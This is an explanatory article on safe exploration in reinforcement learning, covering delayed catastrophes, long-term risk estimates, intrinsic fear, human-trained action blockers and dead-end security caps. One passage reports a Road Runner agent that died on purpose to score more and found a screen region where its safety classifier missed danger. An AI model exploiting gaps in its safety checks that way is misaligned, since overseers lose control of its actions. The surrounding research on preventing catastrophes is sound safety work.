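# Risk-guided exploration and delayed catastrophes in reinforcement learning

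## What a delayed catastrophe is and how its risk can be estimated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The action also changes that state, often with some randomness. Researchers have applied the method to problems such as board games, robot control and energy storage. While learning, the agent will sometimes act badly, and if it drives a car or balances an expensive robot, some of its mistakes do irreversible damage.

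*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this problem safe exploration, meaning how to keep an agent's exploration from causing harm that outweighs what the agent learns from it. Its example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The harm in that example is immediate. A mistake is harder to learn from when the harm comes many steps later, because the action looks harmless and the agent carries on normally for a while before it crashes.

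### How an agent learns from rewards

The rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. The agent tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount, and at γ = 1, delay makes no difference. The value of a state under a policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. A value function gives the expected return for every state, or for every state-action pair, in which case it is usually written Q.

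Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers from experience, without a model of how the surroundings work. Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then revises its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The effect of a distant reward therefore spreads back through the estimates step by step, over repeated visits.

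An agent that always took the action with the highest Q would never discover that another action was better, so it has to explore, trying actions to learn what they lead to. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration rules ignore risk. In helicopter hovering, one of their examples, random exploration may crash the helicopter repeatedly.

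### Catastrophes, delays and dead-ends

Here, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that the agent should rarely or never reach it. Technical papers often use the term "error state". *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines an error state as a final state in which the agent, the learning system or anything outside that system is damaged or injured. The delay is the number of steps between the action that makes a catastrophe likely or certain and the catastrophe itself.

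A small example shows what delay does. An agent stands at a junction. If it turns into the short path it receives +1 at once, but the path is a corridor with no way back, and ten steps later it ends in a catastrophe with a reward of −10. The long path pays nothing for ten steps and then +2. Neither first step carries a penalty, and the first step into the short path even looks better. Without discounting, the returns are −9 and +2. (A small enough discount factor reverses that order.)

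Every state in the corridor is a dead-end. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) use the word for a state from which the agent will reach an undesired final state whatever it does, after a finite but possibly random number of steps. They assume that the agent receives a signal when it enters an undesired final state, but no signal marks the entrance to a dead-end, which may come much earlier. The clearest examples are in medicine. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) aims to identify patient states from which a negative outcome is certain regardless of later treatment, and to estimate how likely each available treatment is to lead to such a state.

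The corridor also makes it hard to tell which action was the mistake. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, describe a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state and the last state is unsafe. An agent can easily detect that the final transition caused the harm, but by then it had no alternative. The mistake was the action that took it into the first state of the chain. Identifying the mistake is even harder in a random environment, where the same action may cause a catastrophe one time and not the next.

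### From a penalty to a probability

In principle, an immediate penalty, meaning a negative reward at the step where the harm occurs, is enough to teach an agent to avoid catastrophes, because Q-learning carries the penalty back to the choice that caused it. But the agent may go through many catastrophes first. In the junction example, consider an agent that starts with all estimates at zero, uses no discounting and a learning rate of 1, happens to try the short path first, and otherwise never explores. After the first trip, it values the turn at +1 and the last step of the corridor at −10. On each later trip, the loss moves back one step. The agent keeps choosing the short path because +1 is higher than the zero it still assigns to the long one. The loss reaches the junction only on the eleventh trip, so the agent goes through eleven catastrophes. This number depends on the update method.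 Methods that wait until the end of an episode and credit the whole return to each step along the way would need only one catastrophe, though even one may be too many.

Penalties are also unreliable after the agent has learned from them. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that trained first under a human overseer who blocked every catastrophic action, and then with negative rewards instead of blocking. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their rate seemed to level off slightly above zero. In the video game Pong, the researchers found that an agent whose catastrophic actions were always blocked still attempted them about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts became less frequent only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero. They think this happens because an agent that rarely meets a danger forgets how to avoid it as it learns other things.

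Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, accept that a large negative reward will generally make an optimal policy avoid error states, but they also object that it leaves the probability of reaching one unknown. A guaranteed loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected value, so a value function assigns them the same value. Their example is a chemical plant where the return stands for the yield. They consider it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale as the yield.

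So they keep a second number beside the value. The long-term risk of a state is the probability that a catastrophe eventually follows from it, given the policy that the agent pursues. With ρ for risk, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that this action leads to state s′, the rule is:

- ρ(s) = 1 if s is a catastrophe;
- ρ(s) = 0 if s is a harmless final state;
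- otherwise ρ(s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′), where the sum runs over all actions and next states.

The risk of a single action is the same average with the first action held fixed: ρ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′). In the junction example, the calculation starts at the crash, which has risk 1, and works backwards. The state before the crash leads only to it, so that state also has risk 1, as does every earlier state in the corridor back to the turn. The long path ends harmlessly, so every state on it has risk 0. The first step towards the crash therefore has a long-term risk of 1 and the first step along the long path has a risk of 0, although neither step carries a penalty.

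Geibel and Wysotzki show that an agent can learn this quantity with the methods it already uses for rewards. They add a separate cost signal, which equals 1 once, just after an error state, and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, the costs of an episode add up to 1 if it contained a catastrophe and 0 if it did not, so their average over episodes is the probability of a catastrophe. A variant of Q-learning will then find the policy with the lowest risk. The estimate moves back up the corridor no faster than a penalty would under the same updates, but it distinguishes a 1% chance of catastrophe from a certain one, and a designer can set a limit on it. It is also independent of the task, so the agent can learn it from other data.

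Long-term risk also differs from the variability of the return, which much of the literature uses to measure risk. Both paths at the junction are fully predictable, so the return has zero variance on each, even though one always ends in the catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki found the same in a small grid world, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

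### The estimate depends on what the agent does next

Because the rule averages over the agent's later choices, a state's long-term risk is defined only relative to a policy. Suppose that a gate leads to the junction. Walking through the gate has a risk of 0.5 for an agent that picks its path by tossing a coin, 0.05 for an ε-greedy agent that has learned to prefer the long path but still chooses at random one time in ten, and 0 for an agent that always takes the long path. The turn into the short path, by contrast, has a risk of 1 under every policy, which means that it leads into a dead-end.

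An agent that learns to estimate risk from its own history may overestimate it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) warn of this in *Learning to be Safe*, where they train a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the long-term risk of an action in a state, on the agent's past behaviour. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious action may look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. The critic needs examples of failure, so the reckless episodes can't simply be left out. Instead, they estimate the risk under a policy that the critic itself restrains, so that the behaviour after a cautious action is cautious too. Their version of the recursion also multiplies the next state's risk by a discount factor, which limits the risk horizon, the number of future steps the estimate covers.

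### Steering away from danger, and toward it

A risk estimate can be used in two opposite ways, and the more familiar is to steer a learner away from danger. García and Fernández divide the methods for this into those that change what the agent tries to achieve and those that change how it explores. Geibel and Wysotzki's method is in the first group. Their agent seeks the highest value among policies whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user, since minimizing risk alone would in many tasks mean doing nothing useful. It gradually increases the weight on value relative to risk until the risk reaches the threshold. They applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the controller had to keep the outflow steady while the level and the concentrations stayed within limits with a set probability. Methods in the second group leave the goal unchanged and use a measure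 of risk to set how likely the agent is to try each action. The secure exploration that Fatemi and colleagues propose for dead-ends is one of these methods.

The other use is failure search. A tester steers a simulation toward the states and actions with the highest estimated risk, to learn how a system fails before anyone relies on it. At the junction, a learner with a good estimate avoids the short path, whereas a tester sends the simulated agent down it. Errors in the estimate also affect the two differently. If the estimate is too low, the learner crashes, while the tester wrongly concludes that the system is safe. If it is too high, the learner gives up reward, while the tester only wastes some simulated runs. A rough estimate that raises many false alarms may therefore be good enough for testing but too crude for training.

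### Where the first failures come from

In both uses, the estimate requires some initial information about catastrophes. The recursion spreads risk backwards from catastrophes, so if the data contain none, a risk of zero for every state fits the data perfectly. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all undesirable situations without outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. *Trial without Error* makes the same point about ordinary agents, which avoid only the catastrophic actions they have already tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) calls learning complex skills without any failures "likely impossible".

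One response is to accept each failure once. Shperberg and colleagues have their agents store every catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and never choose it again. Several agents can share the table, so each can avoid the catastrophes the others have recorded. The method depends on recording the right pair. If the table for the junction holds only the last step of the corridor, it doesn't help, because an agent that has got that far has no other action to choose. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent learns immediately whether an action was catastrophic. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but suggest that someone could run a simulator backwards from the accident to the point of no return, or that experts could investigate, as they do after aircraft accidents.

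The alternative is to let the failures happen where they do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues mention simulation, a slowly moving robot, a human standing by, and existing records of accidents such as car crashes. Such sources only provide knowledge about the states they cover. García and Fernández had already warned that an agent with a good start may later explore states it knows nothing about. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports an example of this problem. In its experiment, an agent had to bring a cart with a balanced pole to a goal, and a pretrained safety policy took over whenever the estimated risk rose too high. In one failed episode, the safety policy took over before the mistake, but the part of the agent that pursued the goal had already moved toward states that the safety policy had seldom visited in training. The paper proposes training the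 safety policy further as future work.

### How much attention delay had received

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 72 papers, selected from 418 found in six digital libraries and published between January 2017 and August 2022. It listed every danger in the papers' experiments, for a total of 178 risk factors. The damage appeared at the next step for 127 of them and was delayed for the other 51 (29%), which came from 32 of the papers.

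That share is probably too high. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues count as delayed any disadvantage that does not show in the next reward, including random starting positions, the presence of an opponent, time limits and lasting pollution of the surroundings. But they class most states in which the agent "dies" as immediate, because the agent loses its ability to act at the next step, so a dead-end long before such a state could go uncounted. The 51 is therefore a loose measure of the kind of delay seen at the junction.

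They found no very rare risk factors among the 178, where "very rare" means that the actions that can trigger the factor do so less than 1% of the time on average. They could not assign a frequency to 35 of the factors, so a few of those may be very rare. In 112 cases, the harmful outcome was certain once the agent took the triggering action.

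## Intrinsic fear: penalising states that come shortly before a catastrophe

An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may still return to it later. To prevent this, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) adds a second network that learns to recognise the states that tend to come shortly before a catastrophe. The agent receives a penalty, the "intrinsic fear", whenever it enters one of these states. Lipton and colleagues first published the method in 2016.

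### Why a trained agent repeats a catastrophe

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q when there are too many states to list in a table. Its estimates all share the same weights, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others. A table stores each estimate separately, so what the agent has learned about a cliff edge stays the same until it visits the edge again.

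A DQN also trains on random batches drawn from a replay buffer of its recent steps. Once the agent learns to avoid crashes, the old examples gradually drop out of the buffer and no new ones come in, so nothing in the training data keeps the value of the dangerous actions low. Their values drift until the agent chooses one of them and crashes again. Lipton and colleagues argue that storing all experience forever would not solve this, because crashes would make up an ever smaller share of it. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" describes the loss and not the crashes.

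A larger penalty doesn't help, because the network forgets the large penalty too. In the Pong experiment in *Trial without Error*, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved, yet the agent kept causing catastrophes. Random action choices were not the main cause, since a blocked agent attempted more catastrophic actions when it always picked its most probable action (0.079 per episode, up from 0.012). The attempts stopped altogether only when the learning rate was also zero. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

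Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and pays a reward equal to the position. Beyond either end, the player falls and dies. The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN soon learns a good policy, but after further training it always goes right. Because the reward rises all the way to the edge, a network that has forgotten the fall tends to assign high values to the last few steps.

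### From a crash to a penalty

The method needs a catastrophe detector, which only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. In the experiments, a catastrophe was a fall or the loss of a life. The designer doesn't have to know what led up to it.

When the detector detects a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and all the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius. With a fear radius of 5, an episode that crashes after 100 steps adds 5 danger states and 95 safe ones. States from stretches without a catastrophe also go into the safe buffer. The algorithm can keep its danger states permanently because catastrophes are rare.

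The fear model F is a network of the same design as the DQN, apart from its output. After every step of the game it trains on a batch in which half the states come from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. For any state, it then gives a score between 0 and 1, which the algorithm subtracts from the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ turns the score into a penalty on the same scale as the reward. If s′ is a terminal catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues print the target without γ, which amounts to setting it to 1. They raise λ gradually from zero because they found that this made training with large fear factors more stable.

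F is described as the probability of a catastrophe within k steps, but training on batches that are half danger states and half safe states pushes it higher. Suppose that 1% of all stored states are danger states, and that a particular state came shortly before a crash on 1 visit in 100. That state is no more dangerous than average, yet the balanced batches teach the model to give it a score of 0.5. F is therefore a warning score, and a designer can't set a limit on it as they could on the long-term risk ρ. F also scores only the state, not the action the agent is about to take.

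### Experiments on toy problems and Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the radius to 5 and the fear factor to 40, with the fear factor reaching full strength after 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs of the game, while the ordinary DQN still died occasionally.

The second test was Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart leaves either end of the screen. An ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate. With intrinsic fear and a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before the failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which the researchers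 think gave the agent more information about how dangerous a state was. When they widened the radius to 20, the agents did far better than the ordinary DQN.

They also tried the simpler remedy of showing the DQN its catastrophic states more often during training. This did no better than the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone. Unfortunately, the paper gives no figures for this comparison, the one that separates the effect of remembering crashes from the effect of an earlier warning.

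For three Atari games, they counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three, but the effect on catastrophes was less consistent:

- In Asteroids, they also had fewer catastrophes.
- In Seaquest, they lost lives about as often as the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted more deaths in exchange for a higher score.
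- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.

The Freeway result is the most dramatic, but it has little to do with forgetting, because the ordinary DQN had never learned the game. The penalty helped there by giving the agent frequent feedback in a game that otherwise rewards only a complete crossing. The evidence that intrinsic fear prevents relapses comes mainly from the two toy problems.

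### What the theory bounds

A penalty on states near a catastrophe could also drive the agent away from good behaviour. The first theorem in the paper limits how much reward the agent can lose this way. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. The policy that is best under the penalty then collects at most λε less reward per step in the original task. This is because the original best policy would incur at most λε per step in penalties, and the best policy under the penalty must score at least as high once penalties are included. Removing the penalties from its score can only raise it.

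With a fear factor of 40, this guarantee is informative only if ε is below 2.5%, because the average reward can't exceed 1. A wider radius makes ε larger. The theorem also covers only reward, not the number of catastrophes.

The second theorem deals with mistakes by the fear model. If the agent uses the same discount factor throughout, the average return it loses by relying on a learned fear model instead of a perfect one is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of the order of

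λ (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

Here N is the number of labelled states and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible fear models is. The loss decreases with N and increases with the fear factor. The proof contains a constant of 3,200, so the bound is useful only when N is very large. An appendix adds a term because the policy changes between updates, which changes the states the agent visits.

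Both theorems take the fear radius as given. A "perfect" fear model labels every state correctly according to that radius, so it labels the fatal choice safe if that choice lies outside the radius.

### When the fatal choice lies outside the radius

In the junction example, the short path leads into a corridor of ten states with no way back. With a radius of 5, the last five states are labelled "dangerous", while the first five and the junction are labelled "safe". The fear model therefore does not penalise the turn that makes the catastrophe certain.

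The ordinary value update can still carry the penalty back. In the same simple agent as before, losses move back one step per trip. If the fear model learns its labels perfectly after the first crash and λ is greater than 1, the penalty first appears on the step into the sixth corridor state and moves back to the turn by the seventh trip, compared with the eleventh without intrinsic fear. With a radius of 10, it would reach the turn on the second trip. A DQN would usually need fewer trips in each case, since it replays every stored step many times. The penalty can travel back any number of steps, although a discount factor below 1 shrinks it at each one.

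However, the update works only on steps that are still in the replay buffer. The danger buffer keeps the fear model trained on the last five states, but nothing keeps the DQN's value for the turn low. Once the old trips have dropped out of the replay buffer, that value can drift upwards again. If the agent then takes the short path, it is first penalised at the sixth corridor state, where it can no longer turn back, so each relapse leads to at least one more catastrophe. In Adventure Seeker, by contrast, an agent that drifts toward the edge is penalised while it can still move away. Lipton and colleagues also noticed that intrinsic fear did not seem to help when the radius was so small that it covered only states from which a catastrophe was already inevitable.

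A wider radius solves only part of the problem. At 10, it covers the whole corridor, but the agent is penalised only after it has taken the turn. At 12, it also covers the junction and the gate in front of it, which the agent must also pass through to reach the harmless long path. Both states therefore appear in both buffers, and the fear model gives them intermediate scores. With a fear factor of 40, a score of just 0.1 at the junction produces a penalty of 4, twice the reward for the long path, so the agent learns to avoid the junction altogether.

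Later methods face the same choice. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, train a model to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. They give the agent this prediction as extra information, not as a penalty, to avoid the excessive caution that early penalties can cause. In a small grid world surrounded by water, they found that a DQN punished for falling in gave low values to nearly every state and moved back and forth near the start until time ran out. But they acknowledge that their model would rate the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state as low risk. They consider such cases untypical of most robots and other high-risk agents, although the medical dead-ends described earlier are a good example.

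Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) compared several horizons in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, along with a model that predicts whether the robot will fail within the next H steps and a filter that uses this prediction to correct the robot's actions. On uneven ground and with harder pushes, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. A horizon of 50 steps tended to do worse, because the model was harder to train and the filter interfered too much. Half a second may be enough to recover from a stumble, but it would not help with a decision made minutes before the failure.

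### Blocking the action at the last moment

*Trial without Error* prevents catastrophes more directly, by blocking the actions that would cause them. For the first four and a half hours of training, a human watched every frame of an Atari game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalised the agent for choosing it. A classifier, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, although this meant more false alarms. Because the Blocker stays in place, it can also stop catastrophic actions that the agent has forgotten to avoid.

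In Pong the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The agent caused no catastrophes in either game. In Road Runner, where any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

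The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid just before they happened, which they call "locally avoidable". In Pong, moving the paddle up at the last moment is enough, so the human only has to see that the catastrophe is imminent and needs no skill at the game. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Blocking the last step of the corridor would also come too late.

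In principle, the human could block the turn at the junction instead. The Blocker classifies a state and an action together, so unlike the fear model, it could block the short path and still allow the long one. But the human would have to know where the short path leads, and the classifier would have to learn this from moments when nothing looks wrong.

The human's time is another limit. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. If the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training robots, hands most of this work to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. A human remains as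 a backup.

Blocking can also prevent the first catastrophe, whereas intrinsic fear needs some catastrophes to fill its danger buffer. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to give an agent fear without requiring catastrophes. They show a memory network a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour, then penalise the agent when its recent observations resemble them. In a simulated environment where death ends the episode without a penalty, the agent learned to avoid dying. The examples have to come from someone who already knows the danger, and the test covered only one environment.

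### Later tests of forgetting

Recent experiments support the explanation that agents forget when examples leave the buffer. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An agent with a replay buffer kept its skills on earlier tasks while the buffer held enough samples from those tasks, and lost them as the samples became scarce. Agents trained with two other methods showed signs of forgetting after the task changed. However, the study measured successful parking, not how often the agents caused a catastrophe.

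Agents trained with methods designed for safety also forget what they learned on earlier tasks. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) tested simulated robots that had to keep moving as their bodies changed. An agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for keeping expected costs below a limit, forgot in every case, by 46.6% on average for one undamaged robot and 15.1% for another. Agents that protected the network weights most important to earlier tasks forgot much less. One of these agents, which was also penalised for unsafe behaviour, had the lowest costs on the second robot.

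*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on three benchmarks. In one, a running robot loses or regains a leg every million steps and must stay below a speed limit. Existing methods generally could not obey the safety limits while retaining earlier skills, and protecting important weights only partly helped. These agents forgot because the researchers changed the task, whereas the agent in Adventure Seeker forgets during an unchanging task because it has become good at avoiding the fall. The speed limit is also a weak test of delay, since the agent is penalised as soon as it breaks the limit.

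Lipton and colleagues described how an agent produces fewer and fewer failures to learn from as it improves. Ju and colleagues address this by keeping unsafe examples in a separate buffer and drawing a fixed share of every batch from it, so that their model doesn't forget earlier kinds of failure. This is essentially the danger buffer of intrinsic fear. The ablation in their main experiments varies the horizon but not the buffer, so it doesn't show how much the separate buffer contributes.

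## Dead-ends: limiting exploration before the point of no return

Intrinsic fear can miss a decisive mistake that lies outside the fear radius. Fatemi and colleagues instead estimate how likely an action is to lead into a dead-end, no matter how long the catastrophe then takes to occur, and use the estimate to limit how often the agent tries that action while exploring.

Their term "undesired final state" is broader than catastrophe. It covers any final state that prevents the agent from achieving the highest possible return, so a drawn game can count as well as a lost life. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application that describes the method in detail, adds to the definition of a dead-end the condition that neither the step into the state nor anything that follows may earn a positive reward.

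It follows that every state the agent can reach from a dead-end is also a dead-end. The agent still has to choose actions there, but none of them can teach it how to reach its goal, so dead-ends waste training time even in a simulation where a crash costs nothing. (By this strict definition, the first state of the short path at the junction is not quite a dead-end, because the step into it pays +1. That makes no difference to the risk estimate, which ignores the rewards of the task.)

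### The bridge effect

Dead-ends do the most damage when many of them lie between the start and a distant reward. Fatemi and colleagues call this the bridge effect. By Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's definition, an environment has a bridge effect if, over any number of steps greater than one, an agent that chooses all its actions at random is more likely to enter a dead-end than to reach a positive reward.

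Suppose an agent must cross a bridge ten steps long. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge, into a long fall that it can't stop. An agent that chooses at random crosses with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each additional step halves the chance, so on a 20-step bridge it is about one in a million. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the far side, ordinary Q-learning has no reward to learn from until the first crossing.

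In practice, random exploration often works much better than this, even though it is exponentially bad in the worst case. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) starts from that puzzle. It builds on an earlier finding that in many environments without randomness, an agent can act optimally by estimating how well each action would turn out if all later actions were random, and then choosing the best one. This is true of the bridge too, because only the safe action can lead to the reward, but a random agent needs about a thousand attempts to see that reward once.

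### The security condition

Fatemi and colleagues propose a condition for exploration that they call security. If an action leads into a dead-end with probability at least p, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − p. With η(a | s) for the probability that the exploring agent picks action a in state s, and the sum running over all dead-ends s′, the condition is:

if Σ P(s′ | s, a) ≥ p, then η(a | s) ≤ 1 − p

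The agent must therefore never take an action that is certain to lead into a dead-end. If an action has an 80% chance of leading into one, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time in that state.

The condition allows actions that risk a dead-end but don't guarantee one, because the best route may require them. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy requires the agent to keep visiting every state that is not a dead-end. If the only way to reach some useful state is risky, an agent that meets this requirement will continue to fall into dead-ends occasionally.

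Security is also weaker than the word suggests, because it limits each action separately. Suppose a state offers one safe action and nine others that each lead into a dead-end 90% of the time. The agent may choose each of the nine with probability 0.1. If it does, it enters a dead-end at that step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In some states, no policy can satisfy the condition at all. If there are only two actions and both carry a risk of 80%, the agent may choose each at most 20% of the time, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

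### A second value function for exploration

An agent can't apply the condition directly, because it knows neither which states are dead-ends nor where its actions lead. Fatemi and colleagues solve this by giving it a second learning problem. This problem has the same states, actions and transitions as the task, but the agent receives −1 when it enters an undesired final state and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The agent learns the values q of this exploration problem by Q-learning, from the same steps it uses to learn the task.

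Fully learned values, written q*, lie between −1 and 0. −q*(s, a) is the probability of an undesired outcome if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible.

Unlike the risk ρ, this number doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it doesn't penalise a harmless action for reckless actions that come later. At the gate in front of the junction, it is 0 even for an agent that chooses at random. But an exploring agent doesn't act as safely as possible, so its real risk is higher than this number.

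The values turn into a limit on exploration through a simple rule, the security cap:

η(a | s) ≤ 1 + q*(s, a)

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* explains why this is enough. The lowest achievable probability of an undesired outcome after an action, −q*, equals P + M, where P is the probability that the action leads straight into a dead-end or an undesired final state, and M is the probability that it avoids both but the agent fails later despite making the best choices. The cap is therefore 1 − P − M. Because M can't be negative, the cap is never higher than 1 − P, as security requires. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent explores, so a designer can apply the cap to any exploration method, provided that the caps on the actions in each state add up to at least 1.

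The argument also shows why the exploration problem has no discounting. Every path from a dead-end eventually collects a reward of −1, so without discounting the dead-end's value is exactly −1, however long the path is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a final state ten steps after the fatal action, the value of that action would be only about −0.35. The cap would then be 0.65, and it would rise towards 1 as the path got longer.

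The simplest method that uses the cap is the secure random walk. It chooses each action in proportion to its cap:

η(a | s) = (1 + q(s, a)) / Σ (1 + q(s, a′))

All estimates start at zero, so at first every action is equally likely. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call this a "presumption of innocence". As the evidence against an action grows, the agent chooses it less often. If every action in a state has a value of −1, the agent is already in a dead-end and picks at random. Dividing by the sum keeps every action within its cap as long as at least one action is free of risk. If every action carries some risk, the division can push an action above its cap. In the state where both actions carry an 80% risk, the agent would choose each half the time.

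The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The agent recognises every undesired final state when it enters one.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the current state contains everything that affects what happens next.
- Some path leads from every state to a final state, so the agent can't wander forever in a region with no exit.
- The exploring agent never stops visiting the states that are not dead-ends.
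- The task values start at zero, and the learning rate meets the standard conditions for Q-learning.

### The cap on a ten-step bridge

Suppose the agent on the ten-step bridge has learned a value of −0.9 for each fatal action and 0 for each safe one. The true value of a fatal action is −1, so the agent has not finished learning. The cap on the probability of each fatal action is 0.1. If the agent takes fatal actions as often as the cap allows, it chooses the safe action nine times out of ten and crosses with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is more than 350 times the chance of the agent that chooses at random.

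The secure random walk does slightly better. It gives the two actions weights of 1 and 0.1, so it chooses the safe one with probability 1/1.1, or 0.91, and crosses about 39% of the time. When the estimates reach −1, it crosses every time.

A longer bridge makes the difference larger. With 20 steps, an agent that takes as much risk as the cap allows crosses with a probability of 0.12, while the random agent's probability is one in a million.

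### Before the warning has travelled back

At the start of training, every cap is 1, so the caps give no protection. The agent receives its first −1 only when it reaches an undesired final state, and Q-learning then has to propagate that value back to the edge of the bridge.

This takes longer than in the corridor at the junction, because the update uses the value of the best next action. A dead-end therefore keeps a value of zero until the agent has tried all its actions and found them all hopeless. Suppose each fatal action leads to its own fall of ten states, each of these states offers two useless actions, and the learning rate is 1. The secure random walk never repeats an action with a value of −1 while another is still untried, so the value of −1 moves back one state every two falls and reaches the fatal action on the 21st fall.

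With ten places to fall from, the agent falls at most 210 times before it knows every fatal action. An agent choosing at random falls 1,023 times on average before its first crossing. If each fall lasts 50 states, the limit rises to 1,010, and the method has almost no advantage on such a short bridge. On a bridge of 20 steps with the same falls, the limit is 2,020, compared with about a million for the random agent. The limit grows with the length of the bridge multiplied by the delay, whereas the random agent's average number of falls doubles with each added step. This is a very large reduction for a simulated agent, but even 210 failures are far too many for a real robot or a patient.

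The cap can work before the agent has learned everything. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* proves that the cap is secure if the values of the dead-ends have reached −1, no estimate is positive, and no other estimate is higher than one more exact update would make it. Dead-ends lead only to other dead-ends or to undesired final states, so their values can reach −1 before the agent knows anything about the rest of the environment. The researchers argue that this makes learning what to avoid exponentially easier than learning what to do, at least when a table stores each value separately and all values start at −1.

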